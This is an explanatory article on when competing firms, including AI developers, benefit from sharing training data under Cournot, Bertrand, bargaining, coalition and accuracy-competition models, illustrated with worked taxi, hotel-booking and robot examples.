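| γ | Cournot, β = 1 | Bertrand, β = 1 | Cournot, β = 1/3 | Bertrand, β = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| approaching 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

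At γ = 0.8 and β = 1, a Cournot leader with 100 units of data shares with any rival that has at least 63, while a Bertrand leader requires at least 77. As the products become identical, the Bertrand leader won't share with any rival that has less data than it does, but the Cournot leader still shares with one that has 71% as much.

The type of competition changes the decision only if the ratio of the laggard's data to the leader's falls between the two break-even ratios. At γ = 0.5, these are so close that few pairs of firms would fall between them. At γ = 0.95, the decision changes for any laggard with 69% to 93% as much data as the leader.

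For firms that sell AI models to developers, the decision to share data may depend on whether they have spare computing capacity. With γ = 0.8 and β = 1/3, a leader with spare capacity would compete as in the Bertrand model and share only with a rival that has at least 72% as much data. If both firms' data centres were full, the Cournot model would describe the market better, and the threshold would fall to 57%. A leader that expects the capacity shortage to end should use the higher threshold, because shared data can't be taken back.

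### A leader with 100 and a laggard with 70

Suppose the two taxi companies have γ = 0.8, a = 0.4, b = 10 and β = 1. The leader has 100 units of data and the laggard has 70, where a unit could be a thousand trips. Without sharing, the leader's cost is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.543. With full sharing, both costs are 0.459. If the most anyone would pay is $5 a kilometre, sharing lowers the leader's cost from $2.50 to $2.29 and the laggard's from $2.71 to $2.29.

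| | Cournot, no sharing | Cournot, full sharing | Bertrand, no sharing | Bertrand, full sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's price | 0.689 | 0.652 | 0.594 | 0.549 |
| Laggard's price | 0.696 | 0.652 | 0.609 | 0.549 |
| Leader's sales | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.260 | 0.251 |
| Laggard's sales | 0.153 | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.251 |
| Leader's profit | 0.0356 | 0.0374 | 0.0243 | 0.0226 |
| Laggard's profit | 0.0234 | 0.0374 | 0.0121 | 0.0226 |

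Sharing data raises the leader's profit by 5% under Cournot but lowers it by 7% under Bertrand, so the leader agrees to share only under Cournot. The laggard would like to share in both cases, since sharing would raise its profit by 59% under Cournot and 87% under Bertrand.

The tests give the same answer. The laggard's cost falls by 0.084, about 2.04 times the leader's fall of 0.041. This ratio is below the Cournot limit of 2.5 but above the Bertrand limit of 1.7.

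We can also split the change in the leader's profit into two steps. If only the leader's cost fell, its profit would rise by 0.0099 under Cournot and 0.0094 under Bertrand. If the laggard's cost then fell too, the leader's profit would fall by 0.0081 under Cournot and 0.0111 under Bertrand.

Sharing data raises the two firms' combined profit under both types of competition. Under Bertrand competition, the laggard gains 0.0105 and the leader loses 0.0017, so the laggard could compensate the leader with a side payment and still gain.

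### Is Cournot's weaker competition the reason?

Tsoy and Konstantinov explain the higher Bertrand threshold by noting that Bertrand competition is known to be more competitive than Cournot competition. If this were the full explanation, lower prices and profits alone would make firms less willing to share data.

The type of competition affects the decision to share data only when one firm has more data than the other. If each taxi company has 100 units of data, sharing lowers both companies' costs from 0.5 to 0.45. When costs are equal, profit is proportional to (1 − c)² under both types of competition, so sharing raises it by 21% in each case. Profit rises from 0.0319 to 0.0386 under Cournot and, though Bertrand firms earn much less, from 0.0193 to 0.0233 under Bertrand.

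For a stronger test, suppose the companies with 100 and 70 units of data set prices, but each owner tells its manager to count a dollar of the rival's profit as 80 cents of the firm's own. Bonanno's analysis implies that two firms with these instructions and equal costs charge the Cournot price when γ is 0.8. After sharing, this market would therefore have the same prices and profits as the Cournot market. But the leader's owner would refuse to share, because the firm's profit would fall from 0.0404 to 0.0374. The leader has more to lose here than under Cournot because, without sharing, the managers leave more of the business to the firm with lower costs, and the leader sells 0.222 units instead of 0.189.

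Weak competition in the sense of high prices therefore isn't enough to make the leader share. The decision depends on how much a firm gains from its own lower cost compared with how much it loses from its rival's. For a small fall in either cost at γ = 0.8, the firm's profit changes as follows, per unit it sells and per dollar by which the cost falls:

| | Cournot | Bertrand |
| --- | --- | --- |
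| The firm's own cost falls | +$1.19 | +$0.81 |
| The rival's cost falls | −$0.48 | −$0.48 |

If the firm's own cost falls by a dollar per unit, it saves a dollar on each unit it sells. Under Cournot, the firm also sells more and its rival cuts back, which raises the gain by 19 cents per unit when γ = 0.8. Under Bertrand, the firm lowers its price and its rival does the same, which reduces the gain by the same amount. For any γ, the increase or reduction is γ²/(4 − γ²) dollars per unit.

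For each unit the firm sells, the loss from the rival's lower cost is 2γ/(4 − γ²) under both types of competition. A Cournot rival causes this loss by selling more, which lowers the price the firm can get, while a Bertrand rival causes it by cutting its price, which takes customers from the firm. So the difference between the two sharing tests comes entirely from how the rival responds when the firm's own cost falls.

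Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008), in *Dynamic efficiency of Cournot and Bertrand competition with cooperative R&D*, give the same explanation for why firms do more research under Cournot. They also find that two firms planning their research together do more of it than two firms planning separately if one firm's research raises the other's profit, which requires enough of the benefit to spill over. The minimum spillover is higher under Bertrand. As a share of research spending, it is γ/2 under Cournot and γ/(2 − γ²) under Bertrand, or 40% and 59% at γ = 0.8. The same two expressions appear under the square roots in the break-even ratios.

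Product similarity affects sharing differently. When the products are more similar (a higher γ), customers switch more readily to a rival that has become cheaper, so the leader loses more from the laggard's improvement. Here, stronger competition does make the leader less willing to share.

### Why harder tasks favour sharing

Tsoy and Konstantinov found that firms are more willing to share when β is lower. They explain that on a harder task, one more data point lowers the cost more. This is true for a firm that already has a lot of data, but it can't explain the decision by itself. A higher b also makes each data point more valuable, but it increases the leader's gain and loss together, so b appears in both D1 and D2 and cancels out of the tests.

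The decision to share data depends on how much the laggard improves compared with the leader. With datasets of 100 and 70, sharing lowers the laggard's cost by 2.04 times as much as the leader's when β is 1, 1.84 times as much when β is 1/2, and 1.78 times as much when β is 1/3. The ratio is higher on easier tasks, where β is larger, because the leader has already learned most of what it can from the data and sharing mainly helps the laggard catch up. The ratio is lower on harder tasks because the leader still has a lot to learn.

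β has a fairly small effect on the break-even ratio. At γ = 0.8, lowering β from 1 to 1/3 reduces the ratio by 0.06 under Cournot competition and 0.05 under Bertrand. Switching from Bertrand to Cournot reduces it by 0.13 when β is 1 and by 0.15 when β is 1/3. Even if β were close to zero, the Bertrand leader would still require a rival with about 69% as much data, which is more than the Cournot leader requires at any β.

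Liu and Gore argue that the exponent β comes from the way language models turn their calculations into probabilities, and that the details of the data mainly affect the coefficients. If they are right, β may not vary much between language models, and a harder kind of text would raise b but leave β at about 1/3. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, this would make sharing more valuable without making the leader more willing to share with a given rival.

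Liu and Gore also suggest that large models may be limited more by the number of training steps than by the amount of unique data. Once a firm has enough good and varied data, it may be able to improve its model by training longer on the same data. A rival's data would then add little, so the leader would have less to gain or lose by sharing.

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, also report larger gains from sharing when tasks are harder. The firms they study compete directly on the quality of their models, whereas they describe Tsoy and Konstantinov's firms as competing on price or quantity.

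### Different skills, customers, costs and demand

So far, the firms have differed only in how much data they hold. Tsoy and Konstantinov also let a, b and β differ between firms under Cournot competition. Sharing doesn't change a, so a difference in a doesn't affect the decision. But a firm is more willing to share when its own b is high or its rival's is low. A rival with a low b already uses its data well, so extra data helps it less. The same is true under Bertrand. If the laggard in the taxi example had a b of 8 instead of 10, its cost would fall by 0.067, or 1.63 times as much as the leader's. That ratio is below the limit of 1.7, so the Bertrand leader would now agree to share.

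The companies may also serve different customers. One company's kilometres might take longer on average because it works in the city centre. Each company's data is then a less reliable guide for the other, so each gives the other's data less weight. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's example, where firms estimate an average, sharing then lowers both firms' costs by less, and the two reductions shrink by the same proportion. If the true averages have a variance of 0.01 around their common mean, sharing with datasets of 100 and 70 brings 55% of the benefit it would bring if the averages were equal. The ratio D2/D1 is still (n1/n2)², so the leader makes the same choice as before. In practice, legal or technical costs are more likely to outweigh the smaller benefit.

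Rising marginal costs make a Cournot leader more willing to share. Suppose the products are identical and each extra unit costs k more to supply than the last. The leader then gains from sharing if (2 + k) × D1 > D2. (The paper prints a looser condition, but this one follows from its equilibrium quantities.) With β = 1, the break-even ratio is 1/√(2 + k), which falls from 0.71 when k is 0 to 0.58 when k is 1. The laggard can't expand as cheaply after its model improves, so it takes less business from the leader. For the same reason, an AI firm whose rival is short of computing power would have less to fear from sharing.

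Changing the form of demand can matter more than any of these. With linear demand, lower prices bring in more sales, and this is how the leader can gain even though the laggard catches up. Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider customers who spend a fixed share of their income on two identical products, however cheap they become. Under Cournot competition, a firm's profit is then

total spending / (1 + c1/c2)²

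where c1 is its own cost and c2 is its rival's. Only the ratio of the costs matters. In the taxi example, the leader earns 27% of total spending without sharing and 25% with it, while the laggard's profit rises from 23% to 25%. Two firms with equal datasets would earn 25% each with or without sharing. A leader whose customers have a fixed budget therefore always loses by sharing, even though it competes in quantities and however hard the learning task is.

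## What changes with partial sharing or more than two firms?

If firms can share part of their data, a leader can take a laggard's data and give back a smaller amount that leaves both firms better off, instead of turning the laggard away. With three or more firms, each firm also has to decide whom to share with, and two firms may do best by leaving out a third.

### Bargaining over how much to share

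Tsoy and Konstantinov let each of two Cournot firms give the other any fraction of its data. Many combinations of fractions raise both firms' profits, so Tsoy and Konstantinov assume the firms choose the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the two firms' gains. If one deal raises profits by 4 and 4 and another by 7 and 2, the firms choose the first, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 7 × 2 = 14.

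This is the only rule with all four of the following properties. It picks a deal where neither firm could do better without the other doing worse. Firms in identical positions gain equally. Changing the units in which either firm measures its profit doesn't change the deal, and neither does ruling out deals the firms wouldn't have chosen anyway.

When data changes costs only a little, a Cournot firm's gain is proportional to twice its own cost reduction minus γ times its rival's. If D1 is the leader's cost reduction and D2 is the laggard's, the firms maximise

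(2 × D1 − γ × D2) × (2 × D2 − γ × D1)

For a given D1, this product is zero when D2/D1 is 2/γ, where the leader gains nothing, or γ/2, where the laggard gains nothing. It is largest when D2/D1 is halfway between these limits. At γ = 0.8, the limits are 2.5 and 0.4, so the leader gives enough data to lower the laggard's cost by 1.45 times as much as its own cost falls. Raising D1 and D2 in proportion makes both firms better off, so the laggard gives all its data.

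The leader gives everything if even that would lower the laggard's cost by less than 1.45 times as much as its own. Otherwise, it gives the fraction

r × ((1 − k × r^β × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^β))^(−1/β) − 1)

where r is the ratio of the laggard's data to the leader's and k is the halfway point, 1/γ + γ/4. For a leader with 100 units of data and a laggard with 20, with γ = 0.8 and β = 1, the fraction is 0.2 × (1/(1 − 0.048) − 1), or about 1%. The laggard gives 20 units and gets one back.

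Tsoy and Konstantinov solve this problem only for Cournot. For Bertrand, we can use the same argument with 2 − γ² in place of 2. The limits are then 1.7 and 0.59, and the leader lowers the laggard's cost by 1.14 times as much as its own. A leader with 100 units would give:

| Laggard's data | Cournot leader gives | Bertrand leader gives | Would the leader agree to full sharing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
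| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | No |
| 50 | 16 | 12 | No |
| 70 | 50 | 34 | Only under Cournot |
| 80 | 85 | 55 | Yes |
| 90 | 100 | 86 | Yes |

With partial sharing, the type of competition affects only how much the leader gives, not whether the firms share.

These figures are approximations that work when b is small compared with 1 − a. (The condition is printed in the theorem as b < 5(1 − a), but the proof requires 5b < 1 − a.) In the example of taxi companies with 100 and 70 units, the imperfect model adds 0.10 to the leader's cost and 0.14 to the laggard's. The exact solution is then 52 units under Cournot and 35 under Bertrand.

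### Why partial sharing rescues some deals and shrinks others

If a leader with 100 units of data and a laggard with 20 shared everything, the laggard's cost would fall 25 times as much as the leader's. A Cournot leader would refuse, because it accepts sharing only if the laggard's cost falls at most 2.5 times as much as its own. But it would share as much as 1.8 units in return for all 20 of the laggard's, and the laggard would accept as little as 0.3. Any amount in between benefits both firms.

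The laggard accepts such a lopsided exchange because data is worth more to a firm that has little of it. When β is 1, one more unit of data lowers the laggard's cost about 25 times as much as the leader's.

Allowing partial sharing can also reduce how much data firms share. Under Cournot, the taxi companies would agree to full sharing, but if they can bargain over what fraction to share, the leader shares only about half its data. The leader's profit then rises by 11%, compared with 5% under full sharing, and the laggard's rises by 38%, compared with 59%. Their combined profit is 4% lower than under full sharing. Under Bertrand, the leader refuses full sharing, but partial sharing raises its profit by 12% and the laggard's by 31%.

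The leader shares a smaller fraction of its data when the products are more alike (higher γ) or the learning task is easier (higher β). With datasets of 100 and 70 and β = 1, a Cournot leader shares everything at γ = 0.5, 50% at γ = 0.8 and 39% as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.8, lowering β to 1/2 raises the fraction from 50% to 66%, and lowering β to 1/3 raises the fraction to 71%.

Bargaining power can matter more than the type of competition. If the Cournot leader could make a final offer, it would give the laggard, which has 70 units, only about 9 units. If the laggard made the final offer instead, it would get all 100 of the leader's units and give about 51 of its own.

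The range of deals that benefit both firms also shrinks faster under Bertrand as the products become more alike. At γ = 0.95 under Cournot, both firms gain if the laggard's cost falls by 0.48 to 2.11 times as much as the leader's. Under Bertrand, that range is only 0.87 to 1.16, so small legal or technical costs could prevent a deal.

The law may limit what firms can share. If only half of each taxi company's customers consent, the laggard can give 35 units, and the Cournot leader gives 25 in return.

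A real agreement would also have to account for data quality. The model assumes every unit of data is equally useful, but a leader that gives 1% of its data could pick its least useful records. Another practical problem is that a firm may leave a joint training project if it starts to lose revenue. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (2024) proposes a method of joint training that reaches the Nash bargaining solution without giving either of two firms a reason to leave.

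### Other costs, customers and demand

Tsoy and Konstantinov vary their assumptions about costs, customers and demand only for full sharing. We can apply the bargaining rule to the same cases, again with Cournot competition, β = 1 and datasets of 100 and 70:

| Case | Units the leader gives |
| --- | --- |
| γ = 0.8 | 50 |
| γ = 0.8, and the laggard's b is 8 instead of 10 | 77 |
| γ = 0.8, and the companies' true averages have a variance of 0.01 | 36 |
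| Identical products | 39 |
| Identical products, and marginal cost rises with output (k = 1) | 65 |
| Identical products, and customers spend a fixed budget | No deal |

Differences between the companies' customers don't affect the decision to share everything, but under partial sharing they reduce the fraction of its data that the leader shares. The laggard learns most of what it can from the leader's data after fewer units, so the leader can share less and still achieve the cost reduction the companies bargained for.

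If customers spend a fixed budget, sharing only part of the data still can't benefit both firms. Profits depend only on the ratio of the two firms' costs, so any exchange that helps one firm hurts the other.

The firms may also have different learning exponents, β. Under full sharing, a Cournot firm is more willing to share if its own β is low or its rival's is high. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove this for datasets above a minimum size, which is about 20 data points when β is 1/3.

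### Three companies

Suppose a third taxi company enters the market, and the three companies have 100, 80 and 60 units of data. Companies that share data now share all of it. With Cournot competition, γ = 0.8, a = 0.4, b = 10 and β = 1, their profits are:

| Companies that share | Profit of the company with 100 | Profit of the company with 80 | Profit of the company with 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
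| None | 0.0243 | 0.0182 | 0.0101 |
| 100 and 80 | 0.0295 | 0.0295 | 0.0063 |
| 100 and 60 | 0.0259 | 0.0118 | 0.0259 |
| 80 and 60 | 0.0165 | 0.0231 | 0.0231 |
| All three | 0.0241 | 0.0241 | 0.0241 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov model the negotiation as a game in which the company with the most data proposes a coalition first. The companies it invites accept or refuse in order of dataset size. If any of them refuses, the proposer can suggest a different coalition. Once a coalition forms, its members leave the game, and the remaining company with the most data makes the next proposal.

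We solve the game backward. If the largest company shared with no one, its profit would fall to 0.0165 because the other two would share with each other. It does best by inviting the company with 80 units, which accepts because this is its best outcome too. The smallest company then earns a profit of 0.0063, less than if nobody had shared.

The two largest companies leave out the third because its joining would cut its own cost by nine times as much as theirs. At γ = 0.8, they would let it join only if its cost fell by at most 2.5 times as much as theirs, the same limit as for a single Cournot leader facing a single laggard.

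An outsider makes a leader more willing to share with one rival, because the pair takes some business from the outsider. With three companies, the limit for forming a pair rises from 2.5 to 3.5 under Cournot. The price formulas imply that it rises from 1.7 to 2.6 under Bertrand. The Bertrand leader with 100 units would therefore gain from full sharing with the laggard that had 70 if a third company stayed outside, although it refused when the two were alone in the market.

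### Simulated markets

Tsoy and Konstantinov solved the coalition game for 10,000 random markets with three or four Cournot firms at each setting. They drew the firms' dataset sizes from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300 or 600. They kept β at 0.9 when varying γ, and γ at 0.8 when varying β.

The measure of cooperation is the average number of firms in a coalition, counting a firm on its own as a coalition of one. With three firms and a standard deviation of 300, the average falls from about 3 when the products are very different to about 1.5 when they are very similar. The average would be 1.5 if two firms shared data and the third was alone. With four firms, the average falls from about 3.5 to 2. Coalitions are generally smaller when the datasets differ more in size.

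The simulations include only Cournot competition, but we can compare it with Bertrand for three firms with equal datasets. If β is 1, two firms that already share data gain from admitting the third when γ is below 0.50 under Cournot and below 0.43 under Bertrand. It is therefore harder to bring every firm into the agreement under Bertrand, even when all have the same amount of data.

Coalitions also get slightly smaller as the learning task gets easier. With three firms and a standard deviation of 300, the average size stays between about 1.498 and 1.499 as β rises from about 0.6 to 1. That difference could come from 20 of the 10,000 markets switching from one pair to no sharing. With four firms and a standard deviation of 600, the average falls from about 1.76 to 1.70.

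### Other rules for forming coalitions

The rules of negotiation can matter as much as the companies' data. Suppose the three taxi companies can only sign a treaty that requires everyone's consent. The largest company refuses, because its profit would fall from 0.0243 to 0.0241, so nobody shares. In general, with m Cournot firms, the largest agrees to such a treaty if

(2 + γ(m − 1)) / n1^β − (2 − γ) / n^β > γ × (the sum of 1/nj^β over all firms)

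where n1 is its own dataset and n is all the firms' data combined. (The condition printed in the paper is correct only for identical products.)

Suppose each company can join or stay out, and those that join share with one another. If the other two have joined, the largest company joins too, because staying out would leave it with 0.0165. Neither of the others gains by leaving, so it is an equilibrium for all three to share. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since a company can't share data alone.

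Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider the case where a group of firms leaves a coalition only if it would gain however the others responded. Their model then always has at least one stable arrangement, meaning one that no group would leave. In the taxi example, one such arrangement is for the two largest companies to share data without the third. But *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stable arrangement may not exist when firms trade fractions of their data and compete on the quality of their predictions.

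Bloch (1995) studied similar coalitions in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*. In the model, firms form associations that lower their costs, such as joint research ventures, and the resulting associations are unequal and inefficient. The taxi example has the same pattern, since the three companies earn 0.065 in total when only the two largest share data and 0.072 when all three do.

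Goyal and Joshi (2000), in *Networks of Collaboration in Oligopoly*, reached a different result by letting firms make separate agreements in pairs, without their existing partners' permission. All firms start identical, and each agreement lowers both partners' costs by the same amount. If agreements cost little, every pair of Cournot firms makes one. With ten firms selling the same product, a firm's own cost reduction raises its sales ten times as much as its partner's reduction lowers them.

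Price-setting firms with identical products make no agreements, because a firm earns a profit only if its cost is lower than everyone else's, and an agreement gives its partner the same cost reduction. But if the products differ, Goyal and Joshi find that every pair makes an agreement under price competition too. So Cournot and Bertrand differ sharply only when products are identical, at least when the firms are equal and each agreement helps both partners equally. Sharing data helps both partners equally only if their datasets are the same size.

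## Does the result hold when firms compete on model quality or learn from use?

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, firms start with a fixed amount of data, use it to lower their costs, and then choose a price or a quantity. Many AI services work differently. A search engine charges its users nothing and attracts them with better results, and a fleet of warehouse robots collects new data every day it runs. In such markets, how strongly customers respond to a better model and whether better models increase total sales can matter more than whether competition is Cournot or Bertrand.

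### Competing on accuracy at fixed prices

Colin-Mourre and colleagues study firms such as hotel booking sites, which recommend rooms at prices that the hotels set. A customer first picks a site, then books if the site recommends something suitable. A firm's profit is its market share times its precision, which is the chance that a visitor buys. More data raises a firm's precision, and more precise firms attract more visitors. With two firms, the first firm's market share is

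P1^r / (P1^r + P2^r)

where P1 and P2 are the firms' precisions and r measures how sensitive customers are to precision. If one firm is twice as precise as the other, it gets twice as many visitors when r is 1 and sixteen times as many when r is 4.

Suppose a firm with N data points has a precision of N/(N + 100), so a firm with 100 points sells to half its visitors. The leader has 100 points, the laggard has 70, and no other firm serves the market. Their profits are:

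| | No sharing | Full sharing | Equal-gain contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, r = 1 | 0.274 | 0.315 | 0.345 |
| Laggard, r = 1 | 0.186 | 0.315 | 0.234 |
| Leader, r = 4 | 0.342 | 0.315 | 0.431 |
| Laggard, r = 4 | 0.130 | 0.315 | 0.163 |

Full sharing raises the leader's precision by 26%, from 0.5 to 0.63, but it also makes the two models equally good. The leader's share of visitors therefore falls to 50%, from 55% when r is 1 or from 68% when r is 4. The better model makes up for the lost visitors when r is 1, but not when r is 4. In this example, the leader agrees to full sharing only if r is below about 2.7.

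For a leader with 100 points, the break-even ratio is 0.50 when r is 1, 0.64 when r is 2, 0.77 when r is 4 and 0.88 when r is 10, and it approaches 1 as customers become more sensitive. The sensitivity r therefore has much the same effect as the substitutability γ in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model.

Harder tasks also favour sharing, as they do in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model. If a firm needed 1,000 points instead of 100 to sell to half its visitors, the leader would gain about 1% from full sharing even when r is 4. The laggard's data would raise the leader's precision by 60%, because the leader would still have so much to learn.

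These firms can't cut prices in response to a rival's better AI model, so the economic model can't show how Cournot and Bertrand competition differ. Meng and colleagues' analysis applies when firms both improve their products with data and set prices, and it arrives at the Bertrand test again.

### The equal-gain contract

The last column of the table shows a contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose. The leader receives all of the laggard's data, which gives it 170 points and raises its precision by 26%. The laggard receives just enough of the leader's data to raise its precision by the same 26%, from 0.412 to 0.519. This takes about 38 points and brings the laggard's total to about 108. Because both precisions rise in the same proportion, market shares don't change, and each firm's profit rises by 26%.

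The amounts of data in the contract don't depend on r, so the firms don't have to agree on how sensitive customers are. They do need to know how precision grows with data, and measuring that can require training many models.

The same reasoning shows why some deal benefits every firm in this model as long as no firm holds all the data. The firms can exchange enough data to raise every precision by the same percentage. Unlike the Cournot firms whose customers spend a fixed budget, these firms gain from equal improvements, because more visitors become buyers. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that no deal can benefit every firm exactly when at least one of them has all the data.

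Equal percentage gains are only one way to divide the benefit. When r is 4 and the leader receives all 70 of the laggard's points, both firms gain if the leader gives anything from 26 to 81 points in return. Firms that bargain freely might not settle on 38. The laggard could object that, when r is 1, its profit rises by only 0.048 while the leader's rises by 0.071. The two firms also earn less in total under the contract than under full sharing (0.579 compared with 0.630 when r is 1).

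Firms in the agreement gain more if other firms also serve the market, because they take visitors from those outside it. If a third site is as precise as the leader and stays outside, the contract raises both members' profits by 36% when r is 1.

### Would firms report their data honestly?

The contract depends on how much data each firm says it has. If each firm sends a copy of its data to a trusted organisation, which gives back the amounts set in the contract, a firm can't claim data it doesn't have. But it can hide some and still use it to train its own model.

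Hiding data lowers a firm's profit in the example. If the leader declares only 80 points, it still receives the laggard's 70. But the two firms look more alike, so the laggard has 125 points instead of 108, and the leader's profit when r is 1 falls from 0.345 to 0.334. If the laggard declares 50 of its 70 points, it receives 17 points instead of 38, and its profit falls from 0.234 to 0.203.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that the contract is strategyproof, meaning a firm can never gain by under-reporting, whatever the others declare. The proof requires each extra data point to improve precision by less than the one before. It covers only the size of the dataset, not the quality of the records.

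### A test with hotel bookings

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on records from the booking site Expedia, training models to predict which of 100 groups of similar hotels a customer had booked. They counted a prediction as correct if the right group was the model's first guess or, in easier versions of the task, among its first three or first five. They measured how accuracy rose with the amount of training data, then divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms.

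The contract raised every firm's profit by between 8% and 68%. The gain was smallest with two firms, the easiest task and the most unequal datasets (12,500 and 7,500 bookings). It was largest with several firms, the hardest task and similar datasets.

These figures depend more on how quickly the models learn than on competition. With no outside firms, the contract raises every firm's profit by the same percentage that the combined data raises the largest firm's accuracy. Gains therefore grow with the number of firms, because dividing 20,000 bookings among more firms leaves the largest with less data to start with. The test measured accuracy with real bookings but used the formula above to predict how customers choose between sites. That formula determines how much business a firm loses when its rival improves, so data on customers switching between sites would be a stronger test.

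Measured accuracy didn't always show diminishing returns as data grew, so the proof that under-reporting never raises a firm's profit doesn't strictly apply. But the possible gains were small, at most 0.038% of profit for a single firm that under-reported and at most 1.42% for either firm when two under-reported together.

### When does an exchange last?

With three or more firms, a deal that benefits everyone can still collapse if some firms would do even better without the others. Tang and colleagues ask when an exchange is core-stable, meaning that no group of firms can leave, share data only among themselves, and all do better. A group considering leaving expects the other firms to respond in the way that is worst for it, by sharing everything with each other.

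In Tang and colleagues' model, a firm cares only about its market share. They prove that if all customers go to the most accurate model, and equally good models split the customers equally, a core-stable exchange always exists. If three identical firms share everything, each has a third of the market. Any two could get half each by leaving and sharing only with each other. This pair is stable. The third firm could offer one member all its data, but that member already has half the market. It could get more only by being more accurate than the third firm, which would then have no customers and no reason to agree.

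The proof for any number of firms also uses the fact that a firm gets nothing unless it is among the most accurate, so every member of a group that leaves must tie for first place. Among the groups that could do this, Tang and colleagues pick the one whose members would each get the largest market share, or the biggest such group if several qualify, and no one can then persuade a member to leave it.

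The outcome changes if customers respond gradually. Suppose each of the three firms has one unit of data, and market shares are proportional to the amount of data each firm can use. When two firms share only with each other, they have 40% of the market each and the third has 20%. The third firm can offer one of them all its data for almost nothing in return. If that firm accepts and stops sharing with its first partner, its share rises to nearly 50%, and the third firm's rises to just over 25%. But the two weaker firms would then do better by sharing with each other, which would give them 40% each, and the process could start again. Sharing among all three isn't stable either, because any two can leave and raise their shares from 33% to 40%. No exchange in this example is core-stable.

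Tang and colleagues count only the data a firm receives from others, which makes the problem worse. In that version, under any agreement among three identical firms, some group can leave and raise every member's market share by almost 50% or more. If there are many firms and shares are proportional to the data they receive, the figure is about 21%.

This does not contradict Tsoy and Konstantinov's result, even though the stable exchange occurs in the more competitive market, where the best model takes everything. A stable agreement is one that lasts, and it can last while leaving a firm out. In the example, two firms have a stable agreement, and the third gets no data and no customers. An agreement among all three fails whether customers respond sharply or gradually.

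The two models also differ in how firms gain from sharing data. In Tang and colleagues' model, firms gain only by taking market share from others, so if the market had only two firms, no exchange could help both. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, lower costs bring in new sales, so two firms can both gain even without a third.

Tang and colleagues show that a stable exchange also exists under gradual response if each group splits its members' combined revenue equally. In the first example, the third firm and the member it tries to tempt away would together have about 75% of the market, so each would get about 37.5%. The member already has 40%, so it would refuse.

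Finding a stable exchange can be hard even where one exists. Tang and colleagues tried a simple procedure for markets in which the firm with the best model wins all the customers. It starts with all the firms and repeatedly removes the one with the least accurate model. With 12 firms, it found a stable exchange in all 30 tests based on Californian house prices and in 89% of 200 randomly generated markets.

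### Machines that learn from use

In the models so far, firms have all their data before they start competing. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) studies firms whose products generate data as they work. Each of two firms buys machines, such as warehouse robots, which work at a basic level of productivity in the first period. In the second period, productivity depends on how many machines were collecting data in the first. A firm learns only from its own machines unless the two firms pool their data, in which case it learns from both firms' machines. The firms decide whether to pool before they buy any machines, and both must agree.

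If the price of the firms' output is fixed, pooling always raises their profits. But each firm still buys too few machines in the first period, because it ignores how much the data from those machines would help its rival. If learning levels off quickly, pooling can even lead the firms to buy fewer machines in that period than they would without it, since the rival's machines then provide most of the useful data.

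When the firms are Cournot competitors, pooling also lowers the price. Suppose that demand is P = a − bQ, each firm has K machines in both periods, and running them costs nothing. Each machine produces ηP units with pooling and ηF without it. The firms then agree to pool if

b < a / (2K(ηP + ηF))

In an example with P = 10 − Q, each machine produces 1 unit in the second period without pooling and 1.1 with pooling:

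| Machines per firm | Price without pooling | Price with pooling | Revenue per firm without pooling | Revenue per firm with pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.60 | 12.00 | 12.32 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 12.00 | 11.22 |

Here b is 1, which is below the limit of 1.19 when each firm has two machines but above the limit of 0.79 when each has three, so the firms pool only when they have two each.

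Demand elasticity explains the difference. Pooling raises both firms' output, which increases their revenue if the elasticity is above 1. With two machines per firm, the elasticity is between 1.3 and 1.5. With three, it is between 0.5 and 0.7, so the lower price costs the firms more than the extra sales bring in. Tong and Manea show that this rule doesn't require linear demand. If the elasticity is the same at every price, firms pool when it is above 1 and refuse to when it is below 1.

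This differs from Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, in which two equal Cournot firms always gain from sharing. The firms in the example have already paid for their machines, so higher productivity only adds to their output and saves them no money. If they could buy all their machines after learning how productive the machines would be, at a constant price per machine, higher productivity would lower the cost of each unit of output, and equal firms would always gain from pooling.

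A single owner of all six machines could avoid the loss by leaving some of them idle, because total revenue is highest at an output of 5. If two firms competed, neither would do this alone. Each would keep all its machines running until its output passed 3.33 units, the Cournot quantity when production costs nothing.

The firms would make the same decision about pooling whether they set quantities or prices, as long as each firm's capacity stayed below 3.33 units. By Kreps and Scheinkman's argument, price-setting firms with so little capacity would charge the same prices as in the table.

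Tong and Manea also solved the full model numerically, letting the firms choose their first machines and buy more later. As the number of competitors rose, the gain from pooling grew slightly in a market with elastic demand and shrank in one close to saturation. In a market where extra output quickly pushed the price down, the gain was negative however many firms competed.

### Learning over a longer period

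Tong and Manea's firms are identical, so neither has a lead to protect. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) studies two firms that repeatedly invest in innovation in a market where user data makes quality cheaper to produce. The paper finds that such markets move towards monopoly under very mild conditions. A leader that expects to win the whole market could therefore lose future profit by sharing, as well as current profit. The single-period break-even ratios may be too low for a firm that is already ahead.

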